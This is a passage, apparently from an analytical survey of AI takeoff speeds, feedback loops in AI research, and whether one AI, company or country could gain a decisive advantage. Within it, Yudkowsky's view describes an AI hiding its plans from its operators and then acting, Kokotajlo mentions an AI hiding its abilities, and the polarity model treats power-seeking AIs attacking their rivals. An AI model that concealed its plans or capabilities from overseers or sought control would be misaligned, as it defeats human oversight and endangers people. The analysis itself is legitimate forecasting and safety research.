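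A more hopeful explanation for the same evidence is that AI companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. If they had stopped getting more chips, they might have looked for different methods and found them. Nobody has tested this, so estimates of r from the past decade may be too high for a world with fixed hardware.

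If the objection is right and experiments are the limiting input, even a company with much better algorithms can't get far ahead without more chips, which it has to get from an industry that also supplies its rivals. However, a company that already owns a large share of the world's chips would have an advantage that secret-sharing or imitation couldn't remove.

### The time each round takes

Training a leading model can take months, which also limits how fast AI can improve itself. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could train a model on ten times the effective scale in a third of the time. If every run were sufficiently shorter than the last, training would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

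Ord examines how far this can go. Most growth models, including the equation dy/dt = y^(1−β), assume that improvements feed back continuously. In reality an AI has to finish improving its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time and proves that an AI's ability reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all future rounds add up to a finite total.
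- The gains from all future rounds add up to an infinite total.

Suppose the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years, so ability would become infinite in that time even if each round added only a fixed amount. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time has no limit, and ability remains finite at every date no matter how much each round adds.

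With β at −1, ability in the continuous equation starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year. If the same improvement arrives in yearly rounds instead, ability is 2 after the first year and 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three. Ability still grows far faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity.

Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. An AI can rewrite its own prompts in seconds, but improving its training takes months, and developing a new technology for printing chips can take decades. Progress might therefore accelerate while automation shortens the generations, settle into very fast exponential growth once they reach their minimum length, and then level off as AI approaches some other limit.

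This makes the six-year date for a singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues less believable, especially since part of the feedback runs through chips. It does much less to rule out dangerously fast progress. As Ord notes, AI that sped up research tenfold and then never accelerated again would still produce a decade of progress every year. Ord doesn't estimate how short the rounds could become, so we can't tell from his paper when the acceleration would end.

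The two conditions also depend on the entire future path, which limits what anyone can learn from data. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would show that progress was accelerating, but not whether it was heading for a singularity.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has already begun to accelerate on its own. In their terms, acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no more human researchers and no more computing power. Their condition is the product of three numbers:

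(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The 2026 model sets the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises an AI system's score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15 percent.

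The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly this period, Anthropic's staff came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded productivity gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

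The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithms have recently been improving tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the measured 9 percent. But inputs have probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to become more valuable as AI improves, so a loop that was too weak in early 2026 could soon be strong enough.

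Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. He starts from the premise that many weak researchers can't always replace one strong one. For example, no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Models that count AI labour as a single quantity leave this difference out, so Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

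Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. With λ, β and σ as in the earlier equations, a software intelligence explosion requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Progress in AI's efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in its capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does more and more of the same tasks, but the tasks people still do slow the research. If only capability improves quickly, AI has to spread a fixed amount of computing over more tasks.

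For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing AI needs for the same work falls about 2.5-fold each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. These rates give a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, he uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take people. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling removes about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. Excluding progress from more computing power, he estimates a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

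This helps show what "fast enough" could mean in Davidson and colleagues' bottleneck result, at least for software research. With research effort growing at its recent rate and σ at 0.61, the share of tasks that only people can do would have to shrink by about 28 percent a year. Tadepalli's figures imply that software progress alone has been shrinking it by almost 70 percent a year. Even with σ at zero, which makes bottlenecks as tight as possible, the return would be about 1.35. But the calculation extrapolates from 96 tasks and assumes that a task's length measures how hard it is for AI. A short task that requires good judgment about which idea to pursue could remain a bottleneck for much longer.

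Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80 percent. He warns that the 49 percent is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The figure also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which would probably lower it. Perhaps the most useful result is that knowing the speed of efficiency progress would narrow the uncertainty. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

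These two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the research, and Tadepalli extends the trend to a time when people do very little of it. Both put the return to software research at about 1, as Davidson and colleagues do. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates rely on overlapping data about algorithms and laboratory staff.

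AI research could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at tasks with results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. It might become very good at such optimisation while hardly improving at less measurable work. Optimising only part of the training process would also have a limited effect. If training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, training becomes twice as efficient, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step.

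A company trying to outgrow its rivals could keep the gains in its own algorithms from this kind of narrow acceleration. But if customers saw little improvement in the work they pay for, the company's revenue would grow much more slowly than its software improved, and it would have less money for the chips that the next stage of growth requires.

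## Gradual takeoff with a dominant leader: Christiano, Kokotajlo and the polarity model

In 2018, Christiano proposed a widely used test for a gradual takeoff, based on world output. He predicts that world output will double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, about six times the current rate, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. However, economic statistics may miss large changes in power when AI software improves much faster than the revenue it brings in.

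### What counts as gradual

Smooth acceleration usually passes this test. In the equation dy/dt = y^(1−β), each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Output passes if each doubling takes more than a quarter as long as the last, so it fails only when β is below −2. With β at −1/2, output passes easily even though it reaches infinity at a finite date.

History mostly fits the same pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases seem to fall between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, where the data are worst.

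A takeoff can pass the test and still feel sudden to the people living through it. The blog post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats output as the sum of what people and AI produce, with AI output tripling every year. If human output stays at 1, the years before the first one-year doubling look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
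| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the small difference, so the economy passes even though growth rises from 2 to 100 percent in only four years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would rise by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the economy would fail.

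### Christiano's reasons and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff mainly because people can usually build a worse version of a technology earlier, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already be very valuable. In a 2021 written exchange, he and Yudkowsky discuss his example of a project that raises money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and could have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

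*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two kinds of exception to gradual progress. Aircraft arrived suddenly partly because very few people were working on them, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't start until all the parts are in place. Guns are more typical. Early ones were worse than crossbows in some ways and improved through many separate inventions. AI already attracts too much investment to resemble early aviation, so a sudden jump would probably require a threshold like the one for nuclear weapons.

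Christiano also expects AI to take over from people as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast at research as they are. He sees no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. If AI took about a year to become twice as useful at that point, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. His gradual takeoff could therefore be over within a few years.

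Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone. He points out that companies can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend far longer getting it approved and distributed, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He also thinks a slightly more capable AI might behave very differently. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its plans from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide all of them might act at once.

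Yudkowsky doubts that having most of the ideas behind a technology produces most of its effects. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also cites humans and chimpanzees, as he did in the 2008 debate. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could make them much better at it. He argues that AI companies look for usefulness directly, so they would normally find such a change early.

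Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a good reason to doubt that economic output will reflect what AI can do, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden jump in AI itself, because a company can use a coding assistant in its own research without a regulator's approval. Christiano expected annual investment in AI and hardware research to reach trillions of dollars before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, so the AI industry's spending is a partial test of their views.

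Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a four-year doubling coming first at 69 percent, about four points lower than before the debate. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

### Power can shift before output does

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the test measures the wrong thing. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could come before output accelerates, because the abilities an AI needs to take control may differ from those that raise output, and may take effect sooner.

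Suppose a company develops economically useful AI in 2030, but businesses need five years to adopt it. If a more dangerous AI arrives in 2033 and needs one year to disable its opponents, people lose control in 2034. That is a year before the useful AI could accelerate growth, even though it was developed three years before the dangerous one.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their fleets dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't clearly speed up until about 1850. The example supports his claim about timing but not the idea of a single winner, because several European powers kept one another in check. One participant in the discussion of his post conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than it had first seemed.

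Christiano remained unconvinced. He expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so these products can change the economy in the months or years before substantially better systems appear. Another reader suggested watching share prices and forecasting sites, since investors might anticipate large profits long before output rose. Watching them would help if the danger came from a company's visible success, but much less if an AI were hiding its abilities.

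The way statisticians measure output can also understate progress. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price, the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If it makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the money still buys only about twice as many as before. World output could therefore fail to reflect an enormous advance in a few industries, including ones that matter for military power.

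### From a head start to a single winner

Bostrom's argument for a single winner compares the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start. If the takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes before its rival begins. In a ten-year takeoff, the same rival is 95 percent of the way through when the leader finishes. A takeoff lasting months or a few years could produce either one winner or several competitors. Finishing the takeoff would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent.

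Even when rivals are on the same path, a fixed delay matters more as growth speeds up. If a quantity doubles every D years and the follower is L years behind, the leader has 2^(L/D) times as much of it.

| Growth | Leader's multiple with a one-year lead | With a six-month lead | With a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.002 |
| Doubling every four years | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
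| Doubling every year | 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Doubling every month | 4,096 | 64 | 2 |

When economies grow at 2 percent a year, a country one year behind the leader has an economy about 2 percent smaller. If output doubled every month, the same delay would make it about 4,000 times smaller. To keep the gap at 2 percent, the follower would have to be within about 21 hours of the leader. Whether faster growth produces a dominant leader therefore depends on whether the delay also shrinks.

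Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the leader's lead might not shrink enough to rule out such an advantage. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of 3 years might therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, or 0.3 years if it were 100 times faster.

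One reader objected that Germany's army of 1939, transported back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry of the time couldn't have supplied enough fuel or steel. Another pointed out that a 30-year lead means something different for a country than for a small AI project. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would need to double about 17 times relative to everyone else to match the world. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of the resources of the region he invaded, and ruled it three years later. His example is evidence that an invader with few resources can win, but it is weak evidence of how often such conquests succeed.

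To explain how a project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that can each publish their discoveries or keep them secret. Everyone can use published ideas, but only the discoverer can use secret ones. The leader then has access to more ideas than any rival without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He thought spies and leaks would speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

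In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and one of them starts a year ahead. Leaks reduce its lead to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. However, if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months equals 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster. He estimated a 30 percent or greater chance that, in a gradual takeoff, one project would be able to take over the world.

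### The mistake about lead time

Kokotajlo later described a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If the leader knows 30 ideas that its rival doesn't, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival later gains 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months, and it needs 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

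How far a leading project pulls ahead depends on how much of its progress is its own. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most progress comes from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only a little, and the delay shrinks.

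We can quantify this by assuming that each project's discoveries are proportional to the ideas it can use, and that both projects keep the same fraction s of their progress secret. When the total pace of discovery rises tenfold, the gap in ideas grows by a factor of 10^s. This gives the following results for a project that starts three years ahead.

| Share of progress each project keeps secret | Lead after a tenfold speedup | Same lead in years at the old pace | After a hundredfold speedup, in years at the old pace |
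|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 30 | 300 |
| 50% | 11 months | 9.5 | 30 |
| 30% | 7 months | 6 | 12 |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 3.8 | 4.8 |

When projects keep only 10 percent of their progress secret, the leader never gets close to a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that if many projects share in the takeoff, a strong automatic force works against any of them gaining a decisive advantage. This was nearly the opposite of his original view.

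The argument still holds if one project does a large part of the important research itself. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 percent of this research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. In the simple model above, a project with that share needs a larger initial lead or a greater speedup to reach his 30-year mark, so his estimate must also rely on other advantages.

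Some processes also won't speed up with research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligent AI might not shorten this time much. If rivals need two years to agree on a joint response, they will still need two years when the technology is moving faster. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely than it was in earlier accelerations, partly for this reason.

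*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the effect of imitation more exact. A follower closes a gap G in a time of

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where a is the progress from its own research and δ is the rate at which knowledge spreads to it from the leader. Suppose that the gap is 12 units and the follower's own research covers one unit a month. It would need 12 months without any diffusion but only about eight if δ is 10 percent a month. In the paper's full simulation, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3. Secrecy can therefore protect a lead more than slowing a rival's own research does.

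Christiano objected, as Hanson had, that a secret project gives up the money it could have earned by selling its technology. Kokotajlo first answered that investors or a parent company could support it for several years. But if the AI economy doubles every year, the share of its output that an investor with constant wealth can buy falls to an eighth of its original size in three years. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this objection and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. A decisive advantage after a gradual takeoff thus seems more likely for a state or a state-backed company than for a company that relies on private investors.

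Rivals could also form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo expects this to be difficult, because a large group leaks more secrets than a single project. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project and might gain a decisive advantage. The coalition would be a single winner only if its members kept acting together after winning.

### A race between attack and defence

Kokotajlo's argument does not explain how an AI with a lead would turn it into control. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this step as a race between an attack and a defence. Their "polarity problem" is to estimate how likely a single AI is to end up controlling the future, once there is at least one AI capable of planning for itself and seeking power.

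The model has two AIs and four durations:

- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of its rival's.
- Takeoff time (TT) is how long each AI needs before it acts freely and can plan an attack or defence.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the rival needs to protect itself.

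The leader can attack at TT + AT, and the rival is safe from LT + TT + DT onwards. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so a single AI remains if

AT < LT + DT

If an attack takes ten days, a defence takes four and the rival lags the leader by five, the rival's defence is ready a day before the attack is complete and both survive. If the lag is seven days, the defence is a day late and the leader wins. The leader also wins whenever the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time.

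In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the lag is probably months, while attacks and defences take days. Their assumed probabilities imply at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner. They also calculate the result when each duration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one to three units. The last row below is a new calculation with the same uncertainty as the row above.

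| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 27 | 30 | 3 | 50% |

These results depend almost entirely on the durations, which nobody has measured for AIs of this kind. The model is more useful for showing which changes matter. If attacks, defences and the lag all become ten times shorter, the outcome stays the same. But suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 40 and the lag is 30, so both AIs survive. If attack and defence become ten times faster while the lag stays at 30 days, the leader can complete its attack in 10 days, but the rival isn't safe until day 34. As in Kokotajlo's argument, fast progress favours the leader if the delay between projects doesn't shrink with everything else.

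### How far to trust the model

Takeoff time cancels out only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both AIs. A rival that copied the leader's methods might need nine months instead of twelve, which would eliminate a three-month lag. A leader that kept its methods secret and took off faster than its rival would extend its lead. Takeoff speed can therefore matter, as Bostrom's argument requires.

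In the model, a successful attack is also permanent and a completed defence is perfect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein took these ideas from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness. If a system has 100 weaknesses and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 percent chance of repairing the one the attacker found. If the defender repairs 99 and the attacker still finds only one, the attack has a 1 percent chance of working. Small investments thus favour attackers, but investments large enough for a very thorough search can favour defenders. Seizing factories, power stations and armies would probably take longer than breaking into computers, so attack times of a few days are harder to believe. Even before they had any defence against AI, states with nuclear weapons could also threaten to retaliate.

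In the simplest version, the leader always attacks. In a more realistic version, it weighs its chance of success against how bad failure would be. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI, peace 60 and a failed attack nothing. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If a failed attack were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, so in their model the leader usually attacks unless failure would be very bad for it.

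Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive, because an AI that is behind without knowing it may lose to a rival while it prepares. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive. An AI with an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals would have a 59 percent chance of defeating them all. A crowded industry with small gaps between projects is therefore less likely to end with a single winner.

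The most doubtful assumption may be that the AIs never bargain. War destroys things that both sides could have divided between them, so rational opponents often have a reason to make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that AIs might lie about their strength or break their promises, and that a leader could accept concessions now and attack later. They allow that large gains from trade could change this. One reader suggested that AIs able to make unbreakable agreements might in effect merge into a single agent. Bargaining could therefore preserve several powers or produce a single one without a war.

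*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines a similar choice for two states deciding whether to develop superintelligence. Each compares its potential gain from racing with its expected loss from a catastrophe, to which the paper assigns a 15 percent probability. Depending on that loss and on the gap in capabilities, both states may prefer to pause, both may race, or the result may depend on whether they trust each other. A leading state won't necessarily attack if the technology that gives it the lead also endangers it. The AIs in the polarity model have no such reason to hold back, since they are already pursuing their own goals.

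The polarity model also does not include an economy. A surviving rival with 1 percent of world output counts as much as one with half, so even a confident prediction that several powers will survive would be consistent with one of them owning nearly everything. A leader that could outgrow its rivals might reach that position without attacking anyone.

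## Davidson's argument that one country or company could outgrow the rest

In the polarity model, the leader wins by attacking its rival. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced more than 99 percent of world output. He sets aside the possibility of other countries intervening by force. He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI probably could, but only with a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology.

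### How a lead in size can grow

Shares of world output stay fixed as long as all countries grow at the same exponential rate. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI can do both mental and physical work. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The curve follows the earlier equation for self-reinforcing growth, with β = −1. An economy's growth rate equals k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster.

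Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, k is 0.001, and they neither trade nor share technology. The larger one initially grows at 6 percent a year and the smaller one at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

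The larger economy's curve reaches infinity after 16.7 years, but an economy can dominate without infinite output. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead of it. If the smaller economy stays 14 years behind, the larger one is 128 times its size once output doubles every two years. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology might eventually let output double within weeks.

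The result depends on growth rates rising with size. If β were above zero, the smaller economy would grow faster in percentage terms and the two shares would move towards equality. The acceleration also hasn't clearly begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of an economic transformation by AI and, as of July 2026, found no decisive evidence of one.

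### Trade and foreign suppliers

Davidson considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so a whole trading bloc grows together. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would outgrow it. With the same k as above, the American share would fall below 5 percent in 12 years.

A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson doubts that the United States could reach that share by making deals with one country at a time. It would lose by walking away from a deal, so it has little bargaining power, and a century of trade hasn't given it a majority of world output.

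An alliance might already produce more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 percent, the European Union 15 percent, and Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia a combined 10.5 percent. That adds up to 50.5 percent, which is only 2 percent more than the rest of the world produces. At 3 percent annual growth, the alliance would be about eight months ahead. If its lead stayed at eight months, it would reach 90 percent of world output only when output was doubling about every two and a half months.

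Isolation also slows the leader's own growth. If the economies of 60 and 40 traded freely and grew as a single economy of 100, their combined output would reach 1,000 after nine years, and the larger country's 60 percent share would be 600. On its own, the larger country needs 15 years to reach 600, though by then it has 86 percent of the two countries' total output.

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover ASML's methods before it could make more of those chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It could therefore threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better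 terms, or it could gradually reduce its dependence on other countries, which Davidson finds especially plausible.

He adds that the loss might not last long. Recovering from such a fall takes 37 years at 3 percent growth, 19 months if output doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. This is a good reply if growth is already extremely fast, but it is weaker if the losses are unequal. If a country with 60 percent of world output loses two thirds of its production and the others lose only half of theirs, it no longer has a majority.

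### Britain's rise and later catch-up

Davidson argues that one country could come to produce more than half of world output, and points to Britain, whose share rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce 73 percent of the world's output. The same increase would give China two thirds.

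The comparison only weakly supports a rapid rise. Britain's share took 400 years to grow eightfold, or about half a percent a year, and more than half of those years were before the Industrial Revolution. For the United States to repeat the increase in ten years, its output would have to grow 23 percent a year relative to the rest of the world's. Britain also started with such a small share that an eightfold increase still left it far short of a majority.

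A head start in automation is a more direct route to a majority. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. At that rate, a two-year head start would let the United States quadruple its output, raising its share from 25 to 57 percent if other countries' output stayed the same. But Binder expects slower growth during the changeover, because very few automated factories exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double for the first time. If all output grew at that pace, a two-year head start would raise the American share to only 32 percent.

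The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by White House economists, examines whether AI could repeat the "Great Divergence", historians' term for the period after 1800 when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Such a gap can last a very long time. Rough estimates put income per person in Mali at a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and about a twenty-fifth today, even though anyone can now read about how steam engines and power stations work.

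Other countries did catch up. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the past 25 years as a period of convergence, in which many developing countries outgrew the richest ones. The Council ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, but cites a Microsoft estimate that the best models from seven countries are within 11 months of one another.

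The paper barely discusses Davidson's scenario directly because AI that can do all human tasks is outside its scope. However, it describes a policy that conflicts with his argument. The Trump administration wants to establish American dominance through technology exports, and the European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Such exports enrich the seller and spread its technology, but they also help other countries grow.

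### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Reliance on trade and foreign suppliers makes isolation expensive, but a large enough country could afford it. Diffusion changes the growth equation itself, because it makes a follower's growth depend partly on what the leader has achieved.

Suppose that in the example with economies of 60 and 40, each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction of the other's. If the fraction is zero, the larger economy has to grow 16-fold to reach 90 percent of the total. If the fraction is one half, it has to grow about 680-fold. If the fraction is one, both economies grow at the same rate, so their shares never change.

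Davidson lists many ways technology can spread. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing how the model's performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Developers can also train a model on the output of any AI that a rival sells access to. Spies and hackers can steal designs, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

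To block all this, a government would have to forbid many sales that make its own companies richer. A company that sells a robot abroad receives the full price but doesn't bear the loss to its country's lead when foreign engineers learn from the robot. So competing companies will sell things that a government seeking dominance would want to keep at home. In principle, the government could charge foreign countries for what they learn as well as for the product, but Davidson thinks this would take very impressive coordination. Banning the sales would also make everyone poorer for a time and shut out friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose.

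Davidson also expects production to spread. If American companies have the best AI, it will be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies competed for this business, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A single AI company without competitors could charge a monopoly price, but the robots would still be in Germany.

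In the second case, who has outgrown whom depends on whether we count output by location or by ownership. Robots in Germany add to German output, and the German government can tax them, even if an American company owns them. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could gradually buy most of the world's machines. If they did, one company could own most of the world economy even though no single country produced most of its output.

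He describes two situations in which a government might make the necessary effort. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI to run the state and the economy, and block any trade that helped other countries catch up. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing restrictions on AI chip exports. He thinks the alliance is more likely, and notes that a bloc led by China could do the same. Even if such an alliance succeeded, several governments and many companies would remain.

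### The fear of later breakaways

The fourth objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of world output. A group of 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join the first group.

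Davidson gives four reasons why the fear might not stop them. People sometimes take such risks, as when they stage coups. Members of a bloc might share an ideology that no smaller group could use to exclude the others. They might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. And if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government the most persuasive.

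However, government control doesn't guarantee that the whole country would benefit. Binder points out that states have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this dependence. A government could therefore hold the country together and still leave most of its citizens with very little.

### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's second argument is that, even without accelerating growth, a country could increase its share of world output by taking resources that nobody owns yet, such as those of the high seas and, above all, space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so using all the energy the Sun emits could raise output about a billionfold if materials didn't run out first.

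If each country claimed space in proportion to its output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the solar system. It could get more if the first to arrive could keep others out, or if it persuaded other countries not to resist by promising to respect their sovereignty. But countries that expected to fall far behind would have good reason to stop the leader early. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

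Even if countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90 percent of world output, although it has only a quarter of the Earth's natural resources. Technology will eventually reach its limits, and then followers can copy everything the leader knows. If output depended only on resources by that point, the leader's share would fall back to a quarter. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep about 90 percent of output, because followers can't copy resources.

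### From output to power

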